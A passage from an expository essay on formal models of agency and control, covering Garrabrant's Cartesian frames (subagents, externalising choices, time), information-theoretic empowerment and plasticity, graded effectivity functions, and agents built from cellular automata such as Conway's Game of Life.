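Garrabrant concludes that what an agent observes depends on the level of description as well as on the agent and the thing observed. In his sense, an agent acts on an observation of a property if it produces the same world as one fixed plan would when the property holds, and the same world as another fixed plan would when it doesn't. If a machine gives off heat when it thinks, a description that includes the heat distinguishes its thoughtful answers from its unthinking ones, so the machine may count as observing the property only in a description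 that leaves the heat out.

This result probably applies far beyond one machine. A physical agent usually has to do something to find a fact out, such as turning its head or storing a record, and it could skip that step if it were going to act the same way whatever the fact was. Under a detailed enough description, it would therefore observe almost nothing. The person with the umbrella observes rain only because the worlds do not specify whether that person looked out of the window. Garrabrant concludes that observation is relative to a description that leaves out such internal differences, though one could instead reject the definition.

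Limiting the machine to its four hot strategies would also make primality observable, while keeping the temperature in the description. The machine would then have every combination of right and wrong answers at the same temperature, so it would observe primality in full detail. It fails to do so now only because it can also stay cool.

### Commitments and teams

Restricting the machine to its hot strategies is a commitment. The operation *commit* keeps only the options that ensure some chosen property $S$:

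$$\mathrm{Commit}_S(C) = (B, E, \star), \quad B = \{a \in A : \forall e \in E\ \ a \cdot e \in S\}, \quad a \star e = a \cdot e.$$

Committing to $S$ deletes rows, as *assume* deletes columns. The committed agent is an *additive subagent* of the original, because adding the missing options back restores the original agent. For example, the driver who hasn't heard of the country road is in the same position as one who knows about it but has committed to avoiding it. After committing to $S$, the agent no longer controls $S$, because $S$ is inevitable in the new frame.

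A member of a team is a *multiplicative subagent*. Suppose that each option of the team is a pair $(x, y)$, where one member chooses $x$ and the other members choose $y$, and that $z$ is the state of everything outside the team. A single function $f(x, y, z)$ gives the resulting world. Then, up to duplicate rows and columns, the team and the member have the frames

$$\text{team: } (X \times Y,\ Z) \qquad\qquad \text{member: } (X,\ Y \times Z).$$

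Both frames describe the same interaction, but for the single member, the colleagues' choices are part of the environment.

A coarse description can hide how an agent is made up as well as what it controls. In one of Shah's examples, Alice and Bob can each press a red button, and the worlds record only whether anyone has pressed it. Together they control the button completely. Alice's frame is the OR lamp, because she can make sure the button is pressed but Bob may press it even if she doesn't. Bob's frame is the same. Shah points out that these two frames are not enough to reconstruct the team. Each includes an environment that might press the button, and the matrix does not show whether that environment is just the other teammate or also includes a third person, Charlie. If the worlds recorded who pressed the button, the individual frames would determine the team's frame.

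Garrabrant and colleagues also define subagents in general, so that the theory covers cases such as a personal assistant who is part of a company's sales department and of the company, but not of its finance department. Their definition treats the larger agent's options as the "worlds" of another frame. The smaller agent and its colleagues jointly determine which option the larger agent takes, and that option then meets the larger agent's environment. If $Z$ is the inner frame, with options $B$ and environment states $F$, and $D$ is the larger agent's frame, with environment states $E$, the smaller agent's frame is

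$$D^\circ(Z) = (B,\ F \times E,\ \diamond), \qquad b \diamond (f, e) = (b \star f) \cdot e.$$

Here $b \star f$ is the larger agent's option that results from $b$ and $f$. The subagent is additive if there is only one possible $f$, so that $b$ alone determines the larger agent's option. It is multiplicative if every option of the larger agent can result from some pair $(b, f)$. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent arises from at most two steps. The larger agent first commits to some of its options, and the subagent is then one member of a team that chooses among them.

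A team can ensure anything that one of its members can, as in coalition logic. It may also be able to prevent things that no member can prevent alone, as the red button shows.

### Moving a choice across the line

Shah's most helpful example for the remaining operations is Alice deciding what to eat. She knows two recipes, curry and soup, and two restaurants, one Thai and one Greek. Nothing outside her affects the result, so she has four options and the environment has one state. If she commits to eating out, only the two restaurants remain.

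She can instead hand over the decision between cooking and eating out while keeping the decisions about details. The operation for this, *externalise*, requires a *partition* of the worlds, which is a division into non-overlapping sets that together cover all of them. Here the partition $V$ has two sets, home-cooked meals and restaurant meals. *Externalise* works in three steps:

1. Put two options in the same group if, in every environment state, they lead to worlds in the same set of $V$. Call the set of groups $B$. Alice has two groups, her recipes and her restaurants.
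2. Let the environment choose the group. Each new environment state is a pair $(b, e)$ of a group and an old environment state.
3. Let the new agent choose a function $q$ that picks one option from every group, so that it is ready for whichever group the environment selects.

Garrabrant and colleagues write $A/B$ for the set of all such functions. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{External}_V(C) = (A/B,\ B \times E,\ \star), \qquad q \star (b, e) = q(b) \cdot e.$$

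For Alice this gives four options and two environment states:

| The new agent's plan | Environment chooses cooking | Environment chooses eating out |
|---|---|---|
| Curry, or the Thai restaurant | curry | Thai |
| Curry, or the Greek restaurant | curry | Greek |
| Soup, or the Thai restaurant | soup | Thai |
| Soup, or the Greek restaurant | soup | Greek |

The new agent does not control whether Alice eats out, but it observes this because it has a plan for every combination. Shah interprets it as a low-level part of Alice's mind that carries out whatever goal a high-level planner sets. The planner is also a multiplicative subagent, with two options, and its environment determines which recipe or restaurant Alice ends up with. The theory can therefore treat one person as a team without first specifying where in the brain one member ends and the other begins.

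*Internalise* moves a choice from the environment to the agent. Applying it to the low-level part of Alice gives that part back the decision about eating out, and merging duplicates then restores Alice's original four options.

But the two operations are not always inverses. The person who can't see the weather has two options and two environment states. Externalising rain changes nothing, because the rain is already outside the person. Internalising rain produces an agent that controls both the umbrella and the weather, with four options and one environment state. Externalising rain from this new agent leaves four options and two environment states, which is the frame of a person who *can* see the weather. Externalising a fact always gives the remaining agent a plan for each of the choices handed over, even if the original agent had no such plans.

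Under another of Garrabrant's eight definitions of observability, a property is observable for an agent with at least one option exactly when internalising it and then externalising it returns the original frame, apart from duplicates. By this test, rain is observable for the sighted person but not for the person who can't see the weather, because the operations add two conditional options that the second person didn't have.

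### Two agents without control, and one with it

A choice between two games can give an agent control that it has in neither game, as the earlier example of the OR lamp and the AND lamp showed. Ramana Kumar's original version of this counterexample, in a comment on *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, uses two games with two options and two environment states each, and only two possible worlds, $x$ and $y$:

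$$C = \begin{pmatrix} y & x \\ x & x \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} x & y \\ y & y \end{pmatrix}$$

If $x$ stands for light, then $C$ is the OR lamp and $D$ is the AND lamp, with some positions relabelled. So neither game's agent controls $x$.

In the sum of the two games, the agent has all four options, and there is one environment state for each pair of a state of $C$ and a state of $D$:

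$$C \oplus D = \begin{pmatrix} y & y & x & x \\ x & x & x & x \\ x & y & x & y \\ y & y & y & y \end{pmatrix}$$

This agent controls $x$ because it can ensure $x$ by choosing the second row, which is all $x$, and prevent $x$ by choosing the fourth, which is all $y$. Each of these two guarantees comes from a different game.

Garrabrant had claimed that this could not happen, and his proof was the single word "Trivial". He explained that early versions of the theory dealt only with ensurable properties and that he had added controllable properties much later. The mistake affected nothing else in the theory, but it is an easy one to make about real organisations. An auditor who finds that no single department controls an outcome has not shown that the organisation doesn't control it. The same is true of teams, since the two flatmates at the XOR lamp have complete control over the light if they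 act together, even though neither has any control alone.

### Yosef, Zoe and the three digits

None of these frames represents time explicitly. If cooperating with someone meant pushing a button every day for five years, all five years of pushing would be a single option. *Time in Cartesian Frames*, the last post in Garrabrant's sequence, uses the *externalise* operation to represent the stages of such a choice.

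Its example is a three-digit binary number that two people write together. Yosef writes the first digit, Zoe sees it and writes the second, and Yosef sees that and writes the third. There are eight possible worlds, one for each number. Zoe has four policies: write 0, write 1, copy the first digit, or write its opposite. Yosef has two choices for the first digit and four policies for the third, which gives him eight options:

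| Yosef's first digit | Yosef's third digit | Zoe writes 0 | Zoe writes 1 | Zoe copies | Zoe writes the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 0 | 1 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| 0 | copies the second | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 0 | opposite of the second | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| 1 | copies the second | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
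| 1 | opposite of the second | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

The second digit is not observable in this frame, even though Yosef sees it before he writes the third. In the column where Zoe copies, the second digit is 0 in the top four rows and 1 in the bottom four, so Yosef's choice affects it, and an agent can't observe a property that it can affect. Yosef can make his third digit depend on Zoe's digit, but he can't make his first digit depend on it.

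To separate the two decisions, Garrabrant externalises the first digit. Yosef's options fall into two groups of four, and the new agent picks one option from each group, so it has $4 \times 4 = 16$ options. There are $2 \times 4 = 8$ environment states, but half are duplicates because only the values of the first two digits matter to the remaining agent. Merging the duplicates leaves a frame with 16 rows and 4 columns. The columns are the possible values of the first two digits (00, 01, 10 and 11), and the rows are all the ways of making the third digit depend on them. The second digit is now observable.

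It may seem odd that Yosef has more options after giving up a decision. Before, a policy for the third digit needed to cover only the first digit he had actually picked. The new agent must have a policy for both possible first digits, so it has more plans to choose from but less influence over the result. This becomes clear if we count how many of the 256 sets of worlds Yosef controls and observes at each stage:

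| Stage | Options | Environment states | Controllable | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first digit | 8 | 4 | 162 | 2 |
| After the first digit | 16 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| After the third digit | 1 | 8 | 0 | 256 |

At the start, there are only four properties that Yosef can neither ensure nor prevent: that the second digit is 0, that it is 1, that it equals the first digit, and that it differs from the first digit. These are the four properties that Zoe's policies can guarantee. After the first digit, Yosef controls a property only if the third digit decides it whatever the first two are. "The third digit is 0" and "the number contains an even number of ones" are two such properties. He now observes every property that depends only on the first two digits. At the end he has nothing left to decide and observes everything, like the powerless bystander in the umbrella example.

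### Why control shrinks and observation grows

To make this general, Garrabrant treats possible worlds as complete histories. Each moment then gives a partition of the worlds, in which two histories are in the same set if they agree up to that moment. Later partitions are finer, because histories that agree up to noon also agree up to eleven o'clock. Write $C_t$ for the frame that results from externalising the partition for time $t$. If $s$ is earlier than $t$, then

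$$\mathrm{Ctrl}(C_t) \subseteq \mathrm{Ctrl}(C_s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{Obs}(C_s) \subseteq \mathrm{Obs}(C_t).$$

The ensurable and preventable properties shrink in the same way as the controllable ones.

Control shrinks over time because the earlier agent can do whatever the later one can. An option of the later agent is a set of instructions, one for each way the intervening choices might have gone. If these instructions guarantee $S$ in every case, the earlier agent can also guarantee $S$ by making any intervening choices and then following the matching instruction.

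For the argument about observation, suppose that the earlier agent can carry out every plan of the form "do $a_0$ if $S$ holds, and $a_1$ if it does not". The later agent must be able to do the same with any two of its own sets of instructions. For each way the intervening choices might have gone, it takes the matching instruction from each set and uses the earlier agent's option that combines them. This option is always available because in every environment state it has the same result as one of the two instructions, and so it fits the same past.

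Garrabrant calls time "a sort of ritual" in which an agent gives up control in exchange for being able to condition its choices on the world. In Shah's chess example, Alice plays white and cannot make her first move depend on Bob's reply. If we externalise her first move, Bob's reply becomes observable for the rest of her decisions. By her third move, she can no longer control her first two moves but can respond to Bob's first two.

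Garrabrant prefers to keep every possible history in these frames and let the partitions separate more of them as time passes. A more familiar way to model time is to eliminate histories as events rule them out. Philosophers and decision theorists call Garrabrant's approach *updateless*. One consequence is that Zoe's move does not change Yosef's frame. Externalising the first two digits gives the same 16-by-4 matrix as externalising only the first, because Yosef makes no decision between the two moments. The second digit therefore counts as observable before Zoe has written it. "Observable after time $t$" means that the agent's remaining decisions can depend on the property, not that the agent already knows it.

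The frame $C_t$ represents the agent from time $t$ onwards, and each later agent is a multiplicative subagent of the earlier ones. Garrabrant finds this more natural than a series of momentary agents, which the theory also allows. In the example, the first momentary agent is the part of Yosef that picks only the first digit. That part and his later self are then members of one team, much like Alice's planner and the part of her that chooses the restaurant.

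### What remains unfinished

With these constructions, frames can represent several features of Emmy, the embedded agent in Demski and Garrabrant's comparison, without giving her fixed input and output channels. She consists of parts, people can describe her at different levels of detail, and she persists while her powers change. Frames are less help with her other difficulties. They don't include preferences, so they can't express the possibility that her parts will work against each other. Coarse descriptions make a world simpler, but the modeller chooses them, so they don't explain how Emmy could find a description small enough to fit in her head.

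Garrabrant writes that much of what he wants from frames concerns time and that he has "only really touched the surface". One gap is that the two results about control and observation hold for any sequence of ever finer partitions, even one that doesn't follow the order of events. If we externalised Yosef's third digit before his first, control would still shrink and observation would still grow, so we can't infer the direction of time from these changes.

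Garrabrant suggests looking instead at pairs of partitions where some part of the agent can choose the first while observing the second. Part of Yosef can choose the third digit while observing the second, but no part of him can choose the first digit while observing the second, because Zoe might copy him. Garrabrant would collect all such pairs and ask how detailed the agent's choice can be for a given amount of observation. He thinks the resulting frontier "looks a lot like time", but he has not developed the idea into a theory.

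He also suspected that observing something only from a certain time onwards and observing it only under a coarse description might be the same phenomenon. A commenter found evidence against this using the prime-number machine. If we relabel every cool outcome as hot, primality becomes observable. But applying *externalise* to the original machine cannot give this frame, because the operation rearranges who chooses what without removing any worlds from the matrix, and the relabelled frame has no cool worlds. Committing the machine to its hot strategies does give an equivalent frame, so in this case the coarse description has the same effect as a loss of options, not the passage of time.

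The hardest problem on Garrabrant's list is what he calls *logical time*. Suppose an agent receives a proof that it will take a certain action, and then has to choose. The proof comes first in clock time, but it exists only because of how the agent would respond to it, so in another sense the agent's choice comes first. Garrabrant wants to say that deciding how to respond comes before the proof in some generalised causal order, and that the full proof is not a true input to the decision. Frames cannot yet express this order, partly because they take the set of possible worlds as given and so are poorly suited to logical uncertainty, which is an agent's uncertainty about what follows from what it already knows.

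## Control as an amount of influence

Real agents can guarantee hardly anything, because a single rare event can defeat every option, as the meteor did in the umbrella example. A driver whose brakes might fail can't ensure that the car stops, and a doctor can't ensure a cure with an antibiotic that works for 95 patients in 100, but both plainly influence what happens.

Leaving brake failure off the list of environment states restores the driver's guarantee, but the doctor's treatment fails too often for its failures to be left out. If control has to be a guarantee, an antibiotic that cures 95 patients in 100 gives her no more control than one that cures 5 in 100. The third view of control replaces this yes-or-no test with a quantity, usually measured in bits.

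### Information from actions to outcomes

The *entropy* of an uncertain state $S$ measures how unpredictable it is:

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, an event with a 90 per cent chance about 0.47 bits, and a certainty 0. The *mutual information* between an action $A$ and a later state $S$ is

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A),$$

where $H(S \mid A)$ is the average entropy that remains once someone knows the action. It measures how much the action reveals about the state, or equally how much the state reveals about the action.

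Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, defined an agent's *empowerment* as the largest value this can take:

$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S).$$

Engineers call this maximum the capacity of the channel from $A$ to $S$. For longer plans, $A$ is a sequence of $n$ actions and $S$ is what the agent senses at the end. Klyubin and his co-authors wanted a general-purpose goal for artificial agents so that designers would not have to invent and adjust a utility function for each task.

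The maximum is taken over how often the agent might take each action. If the agent's actual frequencies were used instead, an agent that always did the same thing would score zero however powerful it was. Empowerment therefore measures what the agent could do, and the frequencies that give the maximum needn't match what it will do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which applies the measure to a person who shares an environment with a robot, uses the maximising policy only to score the person's situation.

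### The lamps in bits

Suppose the other switch, $e$, is up or down with equal probability and the agent can't see it. For the lamp wired to $a$ alone, the light reveals the agent's choice exactly, so empowerment is 1 bit.

For the AND lamp, let the agent put its switch up with probability $p$, so that the lamp is on with probability $p/2$. If the switch is down, the lamp is off and no uncertainty remains. If it is up, the lamp depends on a fair coin and one bit of uncertainty remains. The mutual information is therefore $H(p/2) - p$, where $H(x)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $x$. Its maximum, at $p = 2/5$, is $0.72 - 0.40 = 0.32$ bits. The OR lamp has the same maximum, with up and down exchanged.

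Empowerment is zero for the XOR lamp because the light comes on half the time whichever setting the agent chooses, but this changes if the agent knows something about $e$. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) distinguishes general empowerment, which averages over the possible states of the world before computing the capacity, from context-dependent empowerment, which takes account of the state the agent is in. In the next table, the column for an agent that can't see $e$ uses the general measure. The other two columns show the average of the capacities computed separately for each thing the agent might learn about $e$.

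| The lamp is on when | Agent cannot see *e* | Forecast of *e* is right 9 times in 10 | Agent sees *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* is up (*a* alone) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both are up (AND) | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| at least one is up (OR) | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| exactly one is up (XOR) | 0 | 0.53 | 1 |
| *e* is up (*e* alone) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| in every case (always on) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the forecast, the agent at the XOR lamp gets the result it wants nine times in ten, and its empowerment is $1 - H(0.1) = 0.53$ bits. It still can't ensure or prevent light, because the forecast may be wrong, so a definition of control that requires guarantees doesn't count this influence. Rare events also affect influence much less than control. If a meteor strikes with probability one in a million, a person's influence over whether they carry an umbrella falls from 1 bit to 0.999999 bits, whereas their control disappears.

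These figures assume that $S$ records only whether the lamp is on. If it also recorded the position of the agent's own switch, every lamp in the table would give 1 bit, because the switch would reveal the agent's choice. Empowerment therefore depends on the level of description, as control does. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), which gives the original definition, uses the agent's sensors to set this level. It measures only the influence that the agent's actions have, through the environment, on what its sensors detect. If a robot can push a box but can't sense where the box is, pushing it adds nothing to the robot's empowerment.

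### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world with a known environment, the calculation reduces to counting. The action then settles the later state, so $H(S \mid A) = 0$ and the mutual information is just $H(S)$. With $k$ reachable states, $H(S)$ can't exceed $\log_2 k$, and the agent attains this value by choosing one action for each reachable state and taking these actions equally often. Hence

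$$\text{empowerment} = \log_2 (\text{number of reachable states}).$$

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) uses this formula for noiseless worlds and points to a standard numerical method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, for noisy ones.

In a Cartesian frame, a known environment is a single column, and $k$ is the number of different worlds in it. When Yosef and Zoe write their three-digit number, Yosef's eight options lead to four different numbers whatever Zoe's policy, so he starts with 2 bits. He has 1 bit after writing the first digit and none after writing the third. An agent that knows its column can ensure any world in it, so guarantees and influence agree in this case.

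The formula can give an infinite result for continuous quantities. For example, a cart that can stop at any point on a track has infinitely many reachable positions and so infinite empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) avoids this by adding noise to the agent's sensor and limiting the strength of its actions. The number of bits then depends partly on how much noise the modeller adds.

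### Plasticity and a shared budget

The environment also influences the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's *plasticity* as its capacity to be influenced by what it observes. In the paper's model, the agent and environment take turns sending each other a symbol from a finite list. Each chooses its next symbol based on everything sent so far, and the choice can be random.

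Plain mutual information can't show which side influenced the other in such an exchange. Abel and colleagues therefore start from *directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990. For actions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ and observations $O_1, \dots, O_n$, it is

$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i}; O_i \mid O_{1:i-1}).$$

Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the next observation beyond what earlier observations did. Abel and colleagues extend the formula to any two stretches of time, for instance to measure how much the first ten observations influence the next five actions. Empowerment is the directed information from actions to observations, maximised over a set of possible agents. Plasticity is the directed information from observations to actions, maximised over a set of possible environments.

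In this model, agent and environment are the same kind of mathematical object, so swapping their roles turns empowerment into plasticity. An agent's plasticity is therefore its environment's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker and each is the other's environment, Alice's influence over Bob is Bob's plasticity towards her.

The two quantities compete when we fix one agent, one environment and one stretch of $n$ steps:

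1. Massey's work implies a conservation law. The information flowing from actions to observations and the information flowing back add up to the mutual information between the two sequences.
2. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either sequence.
3. A sequence of $n$ symbols from a list of $k$ has an entropy of at most $n \log_2 k$.

If $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions and $|\mathcal{O}|$ the number of possible observations, it follows that

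$$\text{empowerment} + \text{plasticity} \le n \cdot \min\{\log_2 |\mathcal{O}|,\ \log_2 |\mathcal{A}|\}.$$

(For a stretch from step $a$ to step $b$, Abel and colleagues write $b - a$ instead of $n$. That is one too few when both end steps count, and would rule out any influence within a single step.) Either quantity can reach the limit alone. Plasticity does so when the agent copies a stream of random observations, and empowerment does so when the environment copies a stream of random actions. The exception is that whichever side moves first has nothing to copy at the first step.

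Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the light switches at random and the lever does nothing. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely. In the rooms between, the light is partly random and partly controlled by the lever. As the mouse moves away from the random end, it gains influence over the light but has less to learn from it.

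The bound doesn't always force a trade-off between the two quantities. It doesn't apply when the agent observes in one period and acts on the world in another, and an agent that is using only part of its budget can increase both. The bound also limits the influence that one particular agent actually exerts, whereas Klyubin's empowerment is a maximum over everything the agent might do. If we maximise over agents for one quantity and over environments for the other, both can be as large as the interface allows.

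Abel and colleagues show that, by this measure of actual influence, an agent has zero plasticity in any deterministic environment, because its own past actions already settle what it will observe. By the symmetry of their model, a deterministic agent has zero actual empowerment. For example, a thermostat that follows a fixed rule keeps a room warm, but its actions carry no information that the temperature readings didn't already contain. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. This is plausible only for the maximised quantities, since the actual ones would exclude every agent that follows a fixed rule.

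### Two kinds of trade-off

This budget resembles the theorem that no property is both observable and controllable in a Cartesian frame with at least one environment state. Both results describe a tradeoff between being influenced and having influence. In a frame with only one environment state, the agent can observe only properties that always hold or never hold, much as Abel's agent has no plasticity in a deterministic environment.

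But Garrabrant's theorem is about a single property, and his agent can fully observe one property while fully controlling another. Suppose a person sees the weather and carries an umbrella if and only if it rains. In Garrabrant's frame, this person observes rain and controls whether they have an umbrella. If rain and sun are equally likely, Abel's measure gives them 1 bit of plasticity and no actual empowerment, because the weather determines whether they carry the umbrella. If they ignored the weather and tossed a coin, they would have 1 bit of empowerment and no plasticity. The limit on Abel's measure comes from the size of the interface, since a choice between two actions can carry only one bit. More actions and observations would raise this limit, but they would not make any property both observable and controllable.

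The theories also differ on agents that can't respond. A stone observes everything in Garrabrant's sense, but it has zero plasticity, like anything that behaves the same way whatever it observes. Plasticity is closer to the ordinary meaning of "observe".

### Sensing as a bottleneck

Abel's model doesn't separate what happens in the world from what the agent senses. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) describes sensing and acting as *bridge interfaces*, each of which depends partly on the agent and partly on the world. For example, a person chooses where to look, but something in the world may block the view. The paper covers only finite worlds over a limited time. Csaky calls it a working draft and discloses that a language model drafted candidate proofs, though the proofs of the results below are short.

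Csaky proves that, for a fixed sensor setting and a known starting point, an agent's empowerment over its observations can't exceed its empowerment over the world's state. The world is deterministic once its starting point is known, so each empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations or states the agent can bring about. Each state produces only one observation, and several states can produce the same one, so the agent can't reach more observations than states. An agent that measures its empowerment by its observations may therefore underestimate its empowerment over the world.

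If an agent has some number of bits of uncertainty about a fact, any further evidence that settles it must have at least that much entropy. For a safe with 10,000 equally likely combinations, that is about 13.3 bits. A first attempt at opening it yields only about 0.0015 bits on average, because it almost always fails.

Sometimes an agent has to act before it can get evidence. Csaky defines *interface empowerment* as the logarithm of the number of conditions for sensing that the agent can bring about in the world, such as having a clear line of sight. For example, a person in a windowless room whom no news of the weather will reach can find out whether it is raining only if they can get to a window. Csaky proves more generally that if a fact can be discovered only under certain conditions, and these won't arise by themselves, an agent that discovers it must have some interface empowerment.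 This doesn't conflict with Garrabrant's theorem, because the person controls whether they are at the window, not whether it rains.

Csaky also relates what an agent can sense to what it can guarantee. An agent has *state-conditioned authority* if, for each starting state and each target, some sequence of actions leads from one to the other. It has *overwrite authority* if, for each target, one sequence works from every starting state. The two definitions differ in the order of their quantifiers, as those of β-power and α-power do. If the agent can't rule out either of two starting states, and no single sequence reaches the target from both, it can't guarantee reaching the target. To have that guarantee, it must find out enough about the state or be able to overwrite it.

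### What guarantees still do better

Defenders of guarantees can reply that empowerment depends on a probability distribution that the modeller has to supply. The XOR agent has 0 bits of empowerment if $e$ is a fair coin flip and 1 bit if $e$ is certain, although the XOR function is the same in both cases. Guarantees also rest on an assumption, but a weaker one, because the modeller has to list the possible environment states without assigning them probabilities.

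Empowerment also doesn't depend on which outcomes matter. The AND and OR lamps have the same empowerment in every column of the table, but someone who needs light can guarantee it only with the OR lamp. Csaky gives a more extreme example, in which an agent can either inspect a hidden 4-bit variable that its task depends on or set an irrelevant 8-bit one. An agent that maximises empowerment sets the irrelevant variable, because 8 bits is more than 4. It then has to guess at the task and succeeds one time in sixteen. Csaky built the example to produce this failure, so it doesn't show that the failure is common.

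One answer is to measure the agent's influence over only part of the future state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses a *sensor* to select that part, which would exclude Csaky's irrelevant variable. But someone has to choose the sensor, and AND and OR still get the same score if it records only whether the lamp is on.

The number of bits is also hard to interpret for a single decision. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* notes that a capacity gets its practical meaning from repeated use. An agent that used the AND lamp to signal to a neighbour every evening could send about 0.32 bits per evening over a long period, with as little risk of error as it liked. That rate doesn't tell the agent how likely it is to have light tonight.

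The most serious objection to empowerment as a measure of control is that an opponent can adapt to the agent. The XOR agent's 0.53 bits depend on a forecast of the other switch that is right nine times in ten. A flatmate who wants darkness and learns to predict the agent's choice can keep the lamp dark for good, because the figure is correct only for the flatmate's old habits. Weather doesn't change because someone carries an umbrella, so a forecaster's past record is a reasonable guide to future accuracy. Empowerment is therefore a better measure of influence when the environment doesn't adapt to the agent, and guarantees are better for dealing with agents who may respond.

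### Guarantees that come in degrees

A middle course is to keep the guarantee but let its result be a matter of degree. In the *many-valued effectivity functions* of Kroupa and Teheux, a function $f$ gives each outcome a score from a finite scale between 0 and 1. A coalition's power over $f$ is the highest score it can guarantee. For one agent and its environment, this is

$$\max_a \min_e f(a \cdot e).$$

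Suppose each of two switches controls its own bulb, the agent controls one switch, and $f$ is the fraction of bulbs that are lit. The agent can't ensure that both bulbs are lit, but it can guarantee a score of 1/2 by turning on its own bulb. If the scores are only 0 and 1, the formula reduces to ordinary α-power.

Kroupa and Teheux prove that the yes-or-no powers fully determine these graded powers. An agent can guarantee a score of at least 1/2 exactly when it can force the set of outcomes that score at least 1/2, and the same holds for every other point on the scale. Kroupa and Teheux accept that their approach describes the same games in a richer language and doesn't introduce a new kind of game. The formula still uses the worst environment state, so if the list of states includes a power cut, the guaranteed score for the two bulbs is zero, however rare power cuts are.

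Probabilities can fill this gap if $f$ is the chance of getting the desired result and the agent may choose at random. An XOR agent that tosses an unpredictable fair coin guarantees a 1/2 chance each of light and darkness. An agent at the lamp wired to $e$ alone cannot guarantee a chance above zero of either, so this measure distinguishes the two lamps without assuming anything about how often $e$ is up.

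The modeller can also give probabilities to natural events and still require a guarantee that holds whatever other agents do. If the lamp is wired to $a$ alone and the power fails one evening in a thousand, the agent can guarantee a 99.9 per cent chance of light whatever the flatmate does. Similarly, the doctor can guarantee a 95 per cent chance of a cure with one antibiotic but only 5 per cent with the other.

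## Agents built from the world's own dynamics

Every definition of control so far needs a list of options that someone outside the model must supply. The physical world contains no such list. It has a state and laws that turn that state into the next one, and an agent is some of the matter those laws act on. On the fourth view of control, a model of an embedded agent must therefore start from the world and derive the agent. Researchers have tried this in very different ways, and only some of their models define what the agent can ensure or prevent.

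### A patch of cells as the agent

The simplest worlds for this purpose are *cellular automata*. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. A rule determines each cell's next state from the current states of the cells near it. The same rule applies to every cell at every step, so the starting grid determines every later grid.

Choosing a region of the grid gives a Cartesian frame. Each way of filling the region at the start is an option, each way of filling the rest of the grid is an environment state, and the resulting history is the world. The definitions of ensurable, preventable and inevitable properties then apply unchanged.

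One example is an endless line of cells, where a cell is on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. A one-cell agent is in the same position as someone at the XOR lamp. It affects both of its neighbours, but it can neither ensure nor prevent either of them being on, because each also depends on the cell on its other side. An agent with three adjacent cells controls the middle one for one step, because both of that cell's neighbours belong to the agent.

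In this world, an agent made of $k$ adjacent cells loses control of every individual cell after $(k-1)/2$ steps. A cell is on after $t$ steps if an odd number of certain starting cells were on. These always include the cells $t$ places to its left and right, which are $2t$ places apart. Once $2t$ is greater than $k-1$, at least one of those two cells lies outside the agent, and switching that cell reverses the result. An agent of 101 cells has control for 50 steps. After that, it cannot ensure that any particular cell is on, or that it is off, but changing one of the agent's starting cells would still change some cell on the line at every later step.

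Conway's Game of Life (Life) is a two-dimensional automaton in which patterns can settle down and differences can disappear, so guarantees might last longer there. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Every other cell is off at the next step. Some patterns have no possible predecessor, so it is inevitable that they never form after the start, whichever region counts as the agent.

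### Can a small pattern steer the whole grid?

Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, asked how much a small region could control. In the example, someone fills a square of $10^{20}$ by $10^{20}$ cells in the corner of a grid of $10^{30}$ by $10^{30}$, or one part in $10^{20}$ of the grid. The other cells are random, and the person doesn't know their contents. Can they choose a pattern that makes the whole grid look like a smiling face after $10^{60}$ steps?

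No agent pattern can produce a smiling face in every environment state, as Richard Kennaway proved in a short reply to Flint. If the rest of the grid is empty except for a copy of the agent's pattern in the opposite corner, rotated by 180 degrees, the grid looks the same upside down. Life's rules preserve this symmetry forever, so the grid can never become a smiling face, which lacks it. Charlie Steiner pointed out that the surroundings might also contain a rival trying to draw a frown.

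Flint therefore asks instead for a pattern that works for at least 99 per cent of the possible surroundings. He also asks only that the final state closely resemble a target with a short description, because the region has far fewer possible fillings than the whole grid has possible final states.

Rivals should be very rare in random surroundings. Oscar Cunningham estimated that a random field of $A$ cells will probably contain any given pattern of up to about $\log_2 A$ cells. For Flint's grid this is about 199 cells, or a box of 14 by 14, which is surely too small for a rival. (Cunningham's own figure, a box of 20 by 20, is for a larger grid.)

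The main obstacle is "ash", the scatter of still or repeating small patterns that random surroundings soon settle into. The agent's pattern has to clear this ash, and most machines in Life break when they hit even one stray cell. Cunningham fired gliders, small moving patterns, at a field of ash, hoping that each collision would destroy more than it created. Another commenter who tried this with glider guns got a growing "stalagmite of ash" instead. Dave Greene later reported significant progress and thought a cleaning mechanism now looked much more likely, though still unproven. Nobody in the discussion could answer Flint's amended question.

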